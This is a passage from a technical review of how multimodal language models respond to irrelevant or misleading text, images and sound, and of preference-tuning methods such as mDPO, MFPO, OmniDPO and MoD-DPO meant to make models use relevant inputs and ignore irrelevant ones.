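$$|A-A'|\ \le\ \text{flip rate}\ \le\ (1-A)+(1-A')$$

The lower limit holds because accuracy cannot change by a given amount unless at least that share of the answers changes. The upper limit holds because an answer that is correct both times has not changed, and at least a fraction $A+A'-1$ of the answers are correct both times. Misleading text therefore changed between 78.4% and 94.4% of the answers for InstructBLIP-7B, and between 2.1% and 3.5% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

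Larger models generally resisted misleading text better. In the LLaVA-Next family, accuracy with such text present rose from 28.5% at 7 billion parameters to 93.3% at 110 billion, with a dip at 72 billion. But Qwen2-VL-7B did better than the largest LLaVA-Next model with about a fifteenth of the parameters, so how developers built or trained the Qwen models must also matter.

Even unrelated text can greatly lower accuracy when a model is weak at the task. On Food-101, a set of photographs of dishes, InstructBLIP-7B scored 67.9% on the plain questions, 20.1% with unrelated text and 18.7% with misleading text. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 90.2% on the plain questions and only four points lower with unrelated text, but fell to 31.0% with misleading text.

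Reasoning before answering didn't reliably help. Cai and colleagues tested R1-OneVision-7B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Misleading text lowered its accuracy on Caltech-101 from 96.5% to 84.7%, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 99.3% to 96.8%. The reasoning model's written reasoning sometimes correctly labelled an input irrelevant, but in many other cases it used the input as evidence for a long, invented interpretation.

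### Images added to a text question

On text-only questions, where any added image is irrelevant, all 15 models scored lower with an unrelated photograph than with random pixels. The loss was 0.3 to 10.1 points on OpenBookQA and 0.5 to 4.9 points on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects.

These losses depend on the choice of baseline, which here is an image of random pixels. That baseline is not neutral, since 14 of the 15 models did better on OpenBookQA with a plain black image. Qwen2-VL-2B scored 63.4% with the black image, 59.6% with random pixels and 54.7% with a photograph, so the photograph lowered its score by 4.9 points relative to random pixels or 8.7 points relative to the black image. Every condition includes an image, so the experiment measures the effect of what the image shows but not the effect of attaching one.

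Unrelated screenshots of mobile apps lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy more than photographs did. It fell from 85.9% to 69.3% on OpenBookQA and from 69.3% to 57.0% on MMLU. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 12.2 points on OpenBookQA and 1.5 on MMLU. Screenshots are full of readable words, which may compete with the words of the question, but the experiment does not isolate this cause. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost only 2.8 points on Mini-ImageNet when given a false description of a photograph, so a model that resists distracting text may still be easy to distract with an image.

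Accuracy is a poor guide to the flip rate here because the models make more mistakes to begin with, and corrected mistakes can offset new ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 86.2% to 80.9% with an unrelated photograph, which is compatible with any flip rate from 5.3% to 32.9%. Studies of irrelevant sound avoid this uncertainty by comparing the answers one by one.

### Sound added to a text question

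Li and colleagues gave six audio-language models written questions in arithmetic, science and general knowledge. They attached five seconds of silence, five seconds of synthetic noise, or a recording from FSD50K, a library of everyday sounds and music. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B lost at most 1.4 points of accuracy on the arithmetic and science questions, but 9% to 11% of its answers switched between right and wrong. Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal lost 0.9 to 4.4 points, and 13% to 17% of its answers switched.

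Their data also show that adding a silent soundtrack where there was none changed the answers at least as much as replacing the silence with an everyday sound or noise. For Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on arithmetic, adding silence switched 10.2% of the answers between right and wrong, replacing the silence with an everyday sound switched 8.6%, and replacing it with noise switched 5.7%. For Phi-4-multimodal, the same three figures were 13.0%, 11.2% and 8.3%.

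Li and colleagues found that accuracy fell and more answers changed as they lengthened the silence or noise from 1 to 30 seconds, or raised the noise level from −60 to −20 decibels relative to full scale, a hundredfold increase in amplitude. Larger models of the same design were less affected, but all were still affected. Irrelevant sound also changed more answers at higher sampling temperatures, where the model more often picks a less probable word.

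These switches leave out changes from one wrong answer to another. Sun, Xu and Dou (2026), in *Selective Listening*, also counted those changes on the full test sets of ARC-Challenge (1,172 science questions) and MMLU (14,042). They paired each question with either an everyday sound or five seconds of speech from an audiobook. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, followed by the flip rate, both relative to the same questions without sound.

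| Model (all 2025) | ARC, everyday sound | ARC, speech | MMLU, everyday sound | MMLU, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | −1.0; 9.0% | −1.7; 11.1% | +0.2; 16.1% | −1.4; 18.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | +0.2; 13.8% | −0.9; 16.1% | −0.6; 21.6% | −1.4; 25.2% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | −6.2; 25.0% | −8.5; 26.5% | −6.7; 39.6% | −6.7; 40.5% |
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | −2.4; 26.0% | −5.9; 30.2% | +0.2; 37.5% | −1.2; 39.5% |

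With everyday sounds added to MMLU, 5.8% of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's answers went from right to wrong, 6.0% went from wrong to right, and 4.3% went from one wrong answer to another, so its accuracy barely changed. With speech added, 18.4% of Phi-4-multimodal's answers went from right to wrong and only 11.6% went from wrong to right.

The flip rate was 1 to 4 percentage points higher with speech than with everyday sounds for every model on both benchmarks. To check whether the speech gave away answers, Sun and colleagues searched the transcripts for words shared with the MMLU questions. They read the 28 pairs that the search flagged and found none in which the transcript contained or supported an answer.

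Voxtral picks its words partly at random in these tests, so some of its flips may have nothing to do with the sound. The result for Phi-4-multimodal depends on the setup. With everyday sounds on ARC, 22.5% of its answers switched between right and wrong in Sun and colleagues' test, compared with 16.2% in Li and colleagues' test. The two teams' figures for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B are close, at 11.8% and 11.4%.

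The answers that flip tend to be ones the model was unsure about. When Sun and colleagues added an everyday sound to questions, Qwen2.5-Omni went from right to wrong on some, while its answer stayed stable on others. Before the sound was added, the correct option's average lead in log-odds was 0.21 (odds of about 1.2 to 1) in the first group and 3.74 (about 42 to 1) in the second. Irrelevant sound mostly seems to have a small effect that changes the answer when the options were already close, much like the compression of language models that Dutta and colleagues studied.

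### Where irrelevant sound affects the decision

To find out where in the network this push could be weakened, Sun and colleagues multiplied the output $z_\ell$ of a layer $\ell$ on the audio path by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde z_\ell=\alpha z_\ell$$

A factor of 1 leaves the layer's output unchanged and a factor of 0 removes it. The team then checked whether the model returned to the answer it had given without sound. The most useful layers were late in the audio encoder. The team chose the 26th of 32 layers in Qwen2.5-Omni, the last of 24 in Phi-4-multimodal and the 31st of 32 in Voxtral. They reduced the output to a quarter of its size in Qwen2.5-Omni and Voxtral, and to a tenth in Phi-4-multimodal.

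The intervention lowered the flip rate in all 16 combinations of model, benchmark and sound. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on MMLU with everyday sounds, the rate fell from 16.1% to 12.6%, as the intervention restored 486 more original answers than it disturbed. It removed between 10% and 30% of the flips for the two Qwen models, and between less than 1% and 10% for Phi-4-multimodal and Voxtral.

Activity in Qwen2.5-Omni's late audio layers was only 1% to 2% stronger for questions whose answers flipped to wrong ones than for questions whose answers were stable, so unusually strong activation is not the cause. Replacing a single internal state with its counterpart from the run without sound did not consistently reproduce the whole effect, which suggests that the disturbance is spread over several places in the model.

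The evidence supports the claim that the sound's influence can be reduced at the late audio layers. It doesn't establish Sun and colleagues' stronger conclusion that these layers are a source of the unwanted changes. All sound passes through the encoder before it reaches the language model, so damping the encoder's output would weaken the sound's influence even if the harmful step came later. That step could occur, for example, in the language model's middle layers, where Suharitdamrong and colleagues found that information moves from the sound tokens to the question tokens.

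Most flips also remained after the damping. One likely reason is that damping shrinks the contents of the audio tokens but leaves the tokens in the sequence, and Li and colleagues showed that even a silent soundtrack can change answers. The damped layers also carry information that the model needs for other tasks. When Sun and colleagues kept the damping on during speech transcription, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's word error rate rose from 17.7% to 98.6%, so their proposed remedy switches it off when the instruction is about the audio.

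### Which input wins when two conflict

Unlike silence or a random photograph, some second inputs suggest a different answer from the first, and the model has to choose between them. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built 2,000 such conflicts between a photograph and a short passage of text in *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*. In one, the photograph shows zebras, the passage describes two wildebeests in a dry savanna, and the question is "What animal is shown?"

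The researchers wanted to measure preference and not ability, so they kept only items that even weak models could answer from either input alone. Every model they tested was over 95% accurate with just the photograph or just the passage. They asked each question twice with the two options in opposite order, and discarded answers that changed with the order. The remaining answers give

$$\text{vision ratio}=\frac{S_{\text{vision}}}{S_{\text{vision}}+S_{\text{text}}}$$

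where $S_{\text{vision}}$ and $S_{\text{text}}$ are the shares of items on which the model sided with the photograph and with the passage.

Most of the models followed the text more often than the image. The vision ratio was 13.4% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 16.3% for Qwen2-VL-7B and 26.3% for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. In two newer families, both from 2025, larger models followed the image more often. The ratio rose from 59.6% at 7 billion parameters to 78.6% at 72 billion for Qwen2.5-VL, and from 41.2% at 9 billion to 81.5% at 78 billion for InternVL3. Size had little effect on LLaVA-OneVision, which reached only 30.1% at 72 billion.

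Many of the questions ask what the picture shows, and answering those from the passage instead is an error. Qwen2-VL-7B made this error about five times out of six, although it could read the pictures almost perfectly.

Models with a higher vision ratio also did better on ordinary tests of visual understanding, with a rank correlation of 0.964 across ten models. This doesn't show that the preference causes the better scores, because the ten models come from only a few families and the newer and larger ones tend to score higher on both measures.

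Zhang and colleagues shifted three models' preferences by fine-tuning each model on data that rewarded the input it had tended to neglect. The shift was larger when more of the training data contained conflicts, and larger in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL than in the 3-billion-parameter version. Telling a model to rely on the picture or the text also shifted its preference, though not completely.

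In Selvakumar and colleagues' experiment with swapped soundtracks, the picture overrode the sound. A model's preference for text over pictures does not show whether it will favor pictures or sound.

### Filler compared with misleading content

The most direct comparison of irrelevant and wrong text tests the same model with each on the same kind of question. Zhang and colleagues also did this on PhD, a test of visual hallucination. Qwen2-VL-7B answered 27.6% of the questions correctly with text they describe as irrelevant and 6.0% with wrong text. LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 24.5% and 6.4%. Zhang and colleagues give no scores without added text, so these figures don't show how much either kind lowered accuracy.

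*Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared the effect of a misleading hint with that of damage to the image. The model had to tell apart similar species or types, such as dog breeds. The hint was a sentence like "the bird in the image seems to be a black-footed albatross". The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell, first on multiple-choice questions and then on true/false questions.

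| Change to the input | Images | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background turned grey | Dogs | 1.2; 1.7 | 1.6; 1.0 |
| Colour of the dog altered | Dogs | 6.6; 8.3 | 9.2; 7.0 |
| Blur | Aircraft | 7.2; 18.5 | 5.3; 2.9 |
| Black and white specks | Aircraft | 7.4; 9.2 | 5.0; 3.2 |
| Misleading hint in the text | Birds | 11.0; 42.8 | 9.5; 20.9 |

The hint did the most harm in every column, even though it left the picture unchanged. The comparison is not quite even, because each type of change was tested on a different set of images, and the hint was tested on birds, the hardest set. Without the hint, Qwen2.5-VL answered 71.5% of the true/false bird questions correctly, compared with 89.6% for aircraft and 94.5% for dogs. A model is probably more likely to follow a hint when the image is harder for it to identify.

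Difficulty cannot explain the whole result, however, because the hint pushed Qwen2.5-VL down to 28.7%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Barua and colleagues' formula for combining evidence shows how misleading text can do this by adding evidence for a wrong answer, whereas noise usually just weakens the evidence for the right one. If a clear picture contributes +3 to the log-odds of the correct answer, that answer has a probability of 95%. Blur that halves this contribution leaves +1.5, or 82%, and blur that destroys it leaves the model guessing. A false statement adds a negative term. If that term is −4 and the picture is clear, the total is −1 and the correct answer's probability falls to 27%.

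The effect of misleading text depends heavily on the test. Qwen2-VL-7B lost only 2.7 points on Cai and colleagues' object questions, but it followed the text about 84% of the time on Zhang and colleagues' questions, where the text contradicted the image. The images were easy for the model in both tests, but the texts differed more. Zhang and colleagues wrote coherent passages, 39 words long on average, that describe a whole scene and give reasons for the wrong answer. Neither team tested whether this explains the gap.

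The effect of a misleading hint also depends on the form of the question. Yu and colleagues found that when the categories were broad and easy to tell apart, a misleading hint had little effect on multiple-choice questions but was still effective on true/false ones. They suggest that a list of options lets the model compare the right answer with the wrong one, while a true/false question gives it only one claim to judge. Cai and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for all their diagnostic tests, so the small losses they report for recent models may understate how easily a hint would sway them on a question like "Is a dog visible?"

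## Does ordinary post-training teach a model which input to rely on?

A model can learn much of what multimodal preference tuning teaches without seeing any images. In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tuned Bunny, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 preference pairs about images, then repeated the training with the images removed. The model tuned without images did as well as the one tuned with them, or slightly better, on MMHalBench, a set of questions about images whose answers GPT-4 grades. Standard preference tuning therefore does not reliably teach a model to rely on the image, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers has a similar problem.

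### Why the loss permits it

Let $m$ be the picture and $q$ the question. The DPO loss compares the rewards that the model implicitly assigns to two responses:

$$R(y\mid m,q)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid m,q)},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\ln\sigma\big(R(y_w\mid m,q)-R(y_l\mid m,q)\big)$$

The two rewards share the same picture and differ only in the response. Suppose training raises the log-probability of $y_w$ relative to that of $y_l$ by $g$, whatever the picture shows. The loss is then $-\ln\sigma(\beta g)$, which falls towards zero as $g$ grows. In the barking example, the loss would have fallen just as far if the model had ignored the picture and learned to answer "No" to every question about a visible dog.

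Balanced data closes this loophole for simple questions. If half of the training pictures show a dog, "No" beats "Yes" as often as "Yes" beats "No". The average loss of a model that ignores the picture is then

$$\tfrac12\big[-\ln\sigma(\beta g)-\ln\sigma(-\beta g)\big]\ \ge\ \ln 2$$

and the model has to look at the picture to get below this value, which is 0.693. Longer answers rarely come in such mirrored pairs. One description may be better because it is more cautious, or because it leaves out an object that models often invent, and a model can learn to favour those features from the text alone.

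The experiment with the missing images covers one small model and one benchmark. It shows that the images added little to what DPO taught, but not that the tuned model ignores images when it answers. In *Modality-Fair Preference Optimization for Trustworthy MLLM Alignment*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined that question by adding severe noise to 100 images. A preference-tuned LLaVA-v1.5 showed a gap of only 9% between its performance on the original and the degraded images. Some of the answers may have been easy to guess, so the small gap is consistent with tuning causing the model to neglect images but doesn't prove it.

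### Comparing a good picture with a worse one

mDPO, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, adds a comparison in which the picture is the only thing that changes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cond}}=-\ln\sigma\big(R(y_w\mid m,q)-R(y_w\mid m',q)\big)$$

Here $m'$ is a worse version of the picture, while the question and the response stay the same. If training raises the response's log-probability equally for both pictures, the rewards cancel and this loss stays at 0.693. The loss falls only if the log-probability rises more with the good picture than with the bad one.

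Another part of mDPO, the anchor, fixes a different weakness. DPO depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the loss can fall while the good response becomes less likely. Suppose the chosen response loses 2 nats of log-probability and the rejected one loses 5. With $\beta=0.1$, the DPO loss drops from 0.693 to 0.554, although both responses are now rarer. The anchor is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{anchor}}=-\ln\sigma\big(R(y_w\mid m,q)-\delta\big)$$

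with $\delta=0$ by default. In this example it rises from 0.693 to 0.798, which pushes the chosen response's probability back up. mDPO adds the three losses together with equal weight.

The table shows what each part contributed for Bunny. The last column gives the share of image descriptions that mention an object not in the picture, measured on Object HalBench.

| Training | MMHalBench score (out of 6) | MMHalBench hallucination rate | Descriptions with invented objects |
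|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| DPO + anchor | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% |
| DPO + conditional term | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% |
| mDPO (all three) | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |

The conditional term helped more than the anchor, and the two together helped most. The largest gain was on questions that assume something false about the picture, where the score rose from 1.50 with DPO to 4.17 with mDPO. But on questions about attributes, the score fell from 3.92 for the untuned model to 3.08 with mDPO.

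Some of the fall in invented objects could come from mentioning fewer objects overall. On AMBER, another test of image descriptions, Bunny mentioned 75.6% of the objects in the pictures before tuning and 67.4% after mDPO. But mentioning fewer objects cannot be the whole explanation, because LLaVA-v1.5-7B mentioned slightly more of them after mDPO, and the share of its descriptions with hallucinations still fell from 34.7% to 24.5%.

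The results depended on how the team made the worse picture. A random crop of less than 20% of the original worked best, with invented objects in 27.0% of descriptions, compared with 40.7% when the team used an unrelated image. They think an unrelated image is too easy to recognise as wrong. But a random crop may happen to keep the evidence for the response. The response should then stay just as likely, yet the conditional term still rewards the model for making it less likely.

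Jiang and colleagues address this by damaging only the parts of the picture that the answer depends on. Their method, modality-fair preference optimisation (MFPO), works in three steps:

- A program ranks the words of the preferred response by how closely they connect to its other words, and keeps the top keywords.
- A segmentation model finds the region of the picture that matches each keyword.
- The program adds noise to those regions and leaves the rest of the picture intact.

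In a manual check of 100 examples, 86% of the keywords named important objects. The segmentation model found the right region in over 90% of another 100 examples.

The "fairness" in the name is between the rewards for text and for images. Jiang and colleagues tracked both during training and found that standard preference tuning raised them unevenly. Crude damage to the picture helped only a little. They suggest that the model learns to recognise the damage within a few steps, and training then returns to the differences in the text. The form of the loss makes this plausible, because a comparison that the model already gets right by a wide margin has almost no weight in training. The two rewards grew larger and more equal with more precisely damaged pictures.

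No term in the MFPO loss forces the rewards to be equal. The loss is the sum of a text term, an image term and a margin term, and with the default margin of zero these have the same formulas as in mDPO. MFPO differs from mDPO in the damaged pictures it uses and in its training order, which goes from examples the model is confident about to ones it is uncertain about.

For LLaVA-v1.5-7B, MFPO reduced the share of descriptions with invented objects from 53.6% to 13.4%. The share was 21.7% when MFPO added noise to the whole picture and 16.5% when it added noise to a random 20% of it, so targeting the noise seems to help. mDPO, trained on the same preference data, reached 29.3%. MFPO reached 21.9% even without its image term, so some of its lead over mDPO must come from something other than better use of pictures. The order of training explains little of that lead, because MFPO still reached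 16.0% when it trained on everything at once.

### Comparing a grounded answer with a biased one

A developer can make a worse response instead of making the input worse. *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) generates two kinds of bad answer by hiding part of the input from the model. When the picture is masked, the model has to answer from the question and its language prior. With the text masked, it can only describe the picture, so it produces details nobody asked for. Training then uses the full input, with a good answer as the chosen response and these biased answers as rejected ones.

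Such automatically made pairs contain mistakes. For example, a model that cannot see the picture will probably say that a bear is brown. This answer is biased if the picture shows a polar bear, but if it shows a brown bear, the answer is correct and training against it would teach the model something false.

DPO handles mislabelled pairs badly, because it gives the most weight to the pairs on which the model disagrees most with the label. Let $s$ be the probability that the model's rewards assign to the labelled preference. Zhang and colleagues replace the DPO loss, $-\ln s$, with

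$$\mathcal{L}_k=\frac{1-s^{k}}{k},\qquad s=\sigma\big(R(y_w\mid m,q)-R(y_b\mid m,q)\big),\qquad 0<k\le 1$$

where $y_b$ is the biased response. As $k$ approaches 0, this becomes the DPO loss. At $k=1$ it is simply $1-s$, which learns more slowly but tolerates errors better. The weight of a pair in training is $s^k(1-s)$, compared with $1-s$ for DPO. If the model strongly disagrees with a label, so that $s=0.1$, DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.9. The new loss gives it 0.28 at $k=0.5$ and 0.09 at $k=1$.

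The training program adjusts $k$ during training. In a sample of 100 hand-labelled pairs, the probability gap between the good and the rejected response was usually smaller when the rejected response was not really biased. The program therefore uses a small $k$ when the gap is large and a larger one when it is small. It averages the gap over each batch, so it can make training more cautious overall but cannot identify individual bad pairs. It also gives more weight to whichever kind of pair, ordinary or biased, currently has the larger gap.

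Zhang and colleagues tested the method on VLind-Bench, which measures how well a model resists language priors and common-sense expectations that contradict the picture. Each cell gives the language-prior score, then the common-sense bias score. Higher scores are better.

| Training | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | LLaVA-v1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0; 0.0 | 20.9; 31.5 |
| DPO | 25.4; 39.4 | 21.2; 37.1 |
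| mDPO | 0.4; 0.3 | 16.9; 32.8 |
| Noise-aware, with biased responses | 44.0; 58.9 | 25.1; 42.1 |

The noise-aware method used more training pairs than DPO, but this explains only part of its lead on the smaller model. With equal amounts of data, it still scored 40.9 and 51.3. The noise-tolerant loss also mattered, since ordinary DPO on the biased pairs scored 32.2 and 43.4.

The near-zero result for mDPO is hard to interpret. mDPO includes the whole DPO loss, yet DPO alone raised both scores substantially. The untuned 7B model scored exactly zero on both measures, which may be due to a response pattern such as giving the same answer to every question, and a small change in training could determine whether that pattern persists. The mDPO run was also a competing team's reproduction with default settings. The 13B results are probably a better guide, and they show much smaller differences.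 They still give no sign that mDPO reduces reliance on language priors, although in the same experiments it made models invent fewer objects in their descriptions.

### Separate terms for sound and video

An omni model can fail to use more than one input, so *OMNIDPO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the conditional term to both sound and video. Its dataset contains 9,141 pairs of samples from 1,076 videos with soundtracks. For the preferred answer, an audio model described the sound, and a vision-language model answered the question using the video and this description. The same vision-language model gave the rejected answer without the description.

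The loss for a video $v$ with soundtrack $a$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OmniDPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\lambda_V\mathcal{L}_V+\lambda_A\mathcal{L}_A$$

$$\mathcal{L}_V=-\ln\sigma\big(R(y_w\mid v,a,q)-R(y_w\mid v',a,q)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_A=-\ln\sigma\big(R(y_w\mid v,a,q)-R(y_w\mid v,a',q)\big)$$

where $v'$ and $a'$ are copies with random noise added, and both weights equal 1. Each extra term lowers the loss if the preferred answer becomes less likely when one input is noisy.

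To see what each term does, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni with the sound term only, the video term only and the full loss. They tested each version on AVHBench and three categories of CMM, a benchmark of multimodal hallucination. The CMM columns show how often the model correctly said "no" when asked about an absent object or event. The AVHBench columns show how accurately it judged whether an object was visible and whether a sound was audible.

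| Training | CMM: vision and language | CMM: audio and language | CMM: all three | AVHBench: visible? | AVHBench: audible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 78.0 | 90.5 | 74.1 | 67.6 |
| Sound term only | 82.5 | 82.5 | 93.5 | 80.9 | 76.7 |
| Video term only | 88.5 | 63.0 | 66.0 | 82.4 | 66.3 |
| Full loss | 89.5 | 83.5 | 94.5 | 84.4 | 77.5 |

Training on one input can damage judgements about another. After training with the video term alone, the model's score for rejecting absent sounds fell from 78.0 to 63.0, and its score in the category that combines all three modalities fell from 90.5 to 66.0. Training with the sound term alone did less damage to the vision category, where the score fell from 86.5 to 82.5. The CMM scores come in steps of half a point, so each is probably based on about 200 questions. The four-point fall would then be about eight questions and could be chance,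 but the 15-point fall would be about 30 questions and is less likely to be.

The effect is not universal, because the sound term alone also improved AVHBench answers about what is visible. The experiment also does not show exactly why the full loss avoids the damage. Chen and colleagues suggest that using both terms may balance them, but the full loss also includes the DPO comparison between a better and a worse answer. The video and sound terms contain no wrong answer, so video-only training does not directly penalise a false "yes" about a sound.

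### No reward for stability

mDPO, MFPO and OmniDPO all lower the loss when damage to an input makes the right answer less likely. The noise-aware method compares two answers to one intact input. These methods reward the use of evidence, which is the sensitivity half of the problem. None of them directly penalises a change in the answer when an irrelevant input changes. The closest is the noise-aware method's training against answers full of unwanted visual detail, but even there the model never sees the same question with two different versions of the irrelevant input.

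OmniDPO's loss can reward the wrong behaviour because it applies both extra terms to every training item. Suppose a tuned model gives "No" a probability of 0.9 for "Is a dog visible?", both when the barking is clear and when noise covers it, while the reference model gives 0.4 in both cases. The tuned model is right, and it ignores the soundtrack as it should. But its reward is $0.1\ln(0.9/0.4)=0.081$ with either soundtrack, so the difference is zero and the sound term stays at 0.693, its value at the start of training. Training can reduce this term only by making "No" less likely with noisy barking than with clear barking, which would make a correct answer about the picture depend on the sound. The preferred answers in OmniDPO's own data are meant to draw on the soundtrack, which probably limits the harm.

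### Models trained on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers also rewards lucky guesses, unless developers add a term such as the one in perception-aware policy optimisation. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), Zhao, Shah and colleagues at Apple tested five open models of this kind: SpaceR, Video-R1, Vision-R1, VLAA-Thinker and ViGoRL-Spatial. Developers built all five from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mainly by rewarding checkable answers and not by training on preference pairs, so the results are evidence about a different kind of post-training from DPO.

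The questions test simple visual skills, such as counting objects or telling left from right. Even without interference, the extra training helped little. Across five sets of questions, the five models beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they came from, in only 8 of 25 comparisons. All five did worse than it on questions that need several steps of reasoning.

Zhao and colleagues then misled the models in two ways. In one condition, they put a false caption, such as "This is an image with five chairs", before the question. In the other, they wrote the opening of the model's reasoning, including a false statement about the picture, and let the model continue. Both substantially reduced accuracy. With the false opening, Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker gave the correct option a probability close to zero.

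A separate experiment on locating objects allows a numerical comparison with the original model. Each model drew a box around something described in words, such as a girl in a pink shirt, with and without a false hint that placed it on the wrong side of the picture. The table gives the share of boxes that were correct without the hint, and how much of its average overlap with the true box each model lost when given the hint.

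| Model | Correct boxes, no hint | Loss with false caption | Loss with false reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (starting point) | 86.4% | 6% | not tested |
| VLAA-Thinker | 86.1% | 6% | 22% |
| Vision-R1 | 62.4% | 13% | 11% |
| SpaceR | 75.6% | 39% | 80% |
| Video-R1 | 49.7% | 52% | 19% |

None of these four models resisted the false caption better than the model it was trained from, and three were clearly worse. Part of the reason may be that some had become worse at the task and so had weaker visual evidence to set against the caption. This does not explain why some models lost more than others, since SpaceR located objects better than Vision-R1 but lost three times as much. Post-training does not always have this effect. SenseNova-SI, a version of InternVL3-8B fine-tuned for spatial reasoning, lost only 2% with a false caption, while InternVL3-8B lost 20%.

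The content of the added text causes the harm. The caption "This is an image" left accuracy on the question sets almost unchanged, and a correct caption raised it substantially. Adding a warning that the caption might be wrong restored much of the accuracy lost to false captions, but it also reduced the benefit of correct ones. This suggests that the models follow any statement about the caption's reliability without properly checking the caption against the picture. An "I'm not sure" option did not solve the problem either. With a false caption, the models chose that option in 0.3% to 10% of cases on average, and their accuracy fell slightly further.

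A model can also give the right answer without rejecting false reasoning. In one example, SpaceR continued the false opening, concluded that some yellow apples were at the top of the picture, and then correctly answered "bottom right". Another language model judged whether each final answer matched the reasoning before it, and agreed with the majority of human judges in 91.8% of 600 cases. The models that best withstood the misleading text also contradicted their own reasoning most often. They seem to have kept the right answer partly by not basing it on the written reasoning, which makes that reasoning a poor guide to which input the model used.

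The closed models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost less accuracy, and their reasoning matched their answers more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most robust. The comparison is less exact for false reasoning. Because the researchers could not write the opening of a closed model's reasoning themselves, they instructed the model to begin with the false statement, and they excluded cases in which a model gave no answer.

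Even the closed models followed no consistent rule when the text and image conflicted. When told that a picture showed two cats, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified one as a reflection and correctly answered "one". It counted four bananas in another picture but answered "zero", because it treated the prompt's statement that there were none as a premise of the puzzle. That reading is defensible, but the model did not apply it to the cats.

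### Training on misleading captions

The Apple team also tried to remove the weakness through training. They ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with about 47,000 questions on spatial relations and counting, and some runs added 2,100 geometry problems. In the augmented version, the model saw extra text 40% of the time it was given a spatial or counting question. This text was divided equally among correct captions, false captions, correct openings for the reasoning and false openings. The team included correct text so that the model could not simply learn to distrust all added text.

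This worked well for false captions. Accuracy was almost as high with them as without them, and the model often began with its own description of the picture. It helped less with false openings to the reasoning. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model treats a caption as outside information that it can reject, but strongly tends to continue reasoning that appears to be its own. In all versions of the training, the reasoning generally matched the answers less well as accuracy improved. Results also varied widely between random seeds, sometimes more than between choices of training data, so the size of any one improvement is uncertain.

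One attempt to stop the reasoning from drifting away from the answers gave credit for a correct answer only if the reasoning supported it. This kept the two consistent, but the models tended to rely too much on misleading text. Combining this reward with the augmented data made training unstable and often caused the model's output to collapse. The likely cause is that copying a correct caption is an easy way to earn the full reward, since it produces both a right answer and matching reasoning. In one test, a false caption named celery sticks as the item between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates. The model trained with both changes repeated the caption and answered "celery sticks", while the one trained only on the augmented data described the picture and correctly answered "carrot sticks".

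## How can a preference loss train invariance and sensitivity together?

A preference loss can train both invariance and sensitivity if it treats corruption of the relevant and irrelevant inputs in opposite ways. If a question is about the picture, MoD-DPO (modality-decoupled direct preference optimisation) penalises the model for changing its answer when the soundtrack is noisy and rewards it for changing its answer when the picture is noisy. For questions about the sound, it does the reverse. Chen and colleagues' OmniDPO instead rewards the model for depending on both inputs, whatever the question is about.

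Chaubey and colleagues state both requirements explicitly in their objective. The loss they derive from it is less direct, since the noisy inputs affect only how much the model learns from each pair of responses.

### The objective

Let $a$ be the soundtrack, $v$ the picture, $q$ a question about the picture and $y$ a response. MoD-DPO adds two KL terms to the standard objective of preference tuning:

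$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(a,v,q,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)-\beta_{\mathrm{inv}}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{inv}}\big)+\beta_{\mathrm{sens}}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{sens}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the outputs of the model in training and of the reference model on the clean inputs. The other two distributions come from the model in training as well, but on corrupted inputs:

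$$\pi_{\mathrm{inv}}(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid a',v,q),\qquad \pi_{\mathrm{sens}}(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid a,v',q)$$

Chaubey and colleagues make the corrupted soundtrack $a'$ and picture $v'$ before training by adding heavy noise to copies of the originals. With $\beta=0.1$, they chose $\beta_{\mathrm{inv}}=0.02$ and $\beta_{\mathrm{sens}}=0.05$ by trying several values.

The method treats $\pi_{\mathrm{inv}}$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{sens}}$ as constants within each training step and recomputes them for the next. This makes the mathematics tractable, because only the output on the clean inputs has to be optimised. It also strongly affects what the model learns.

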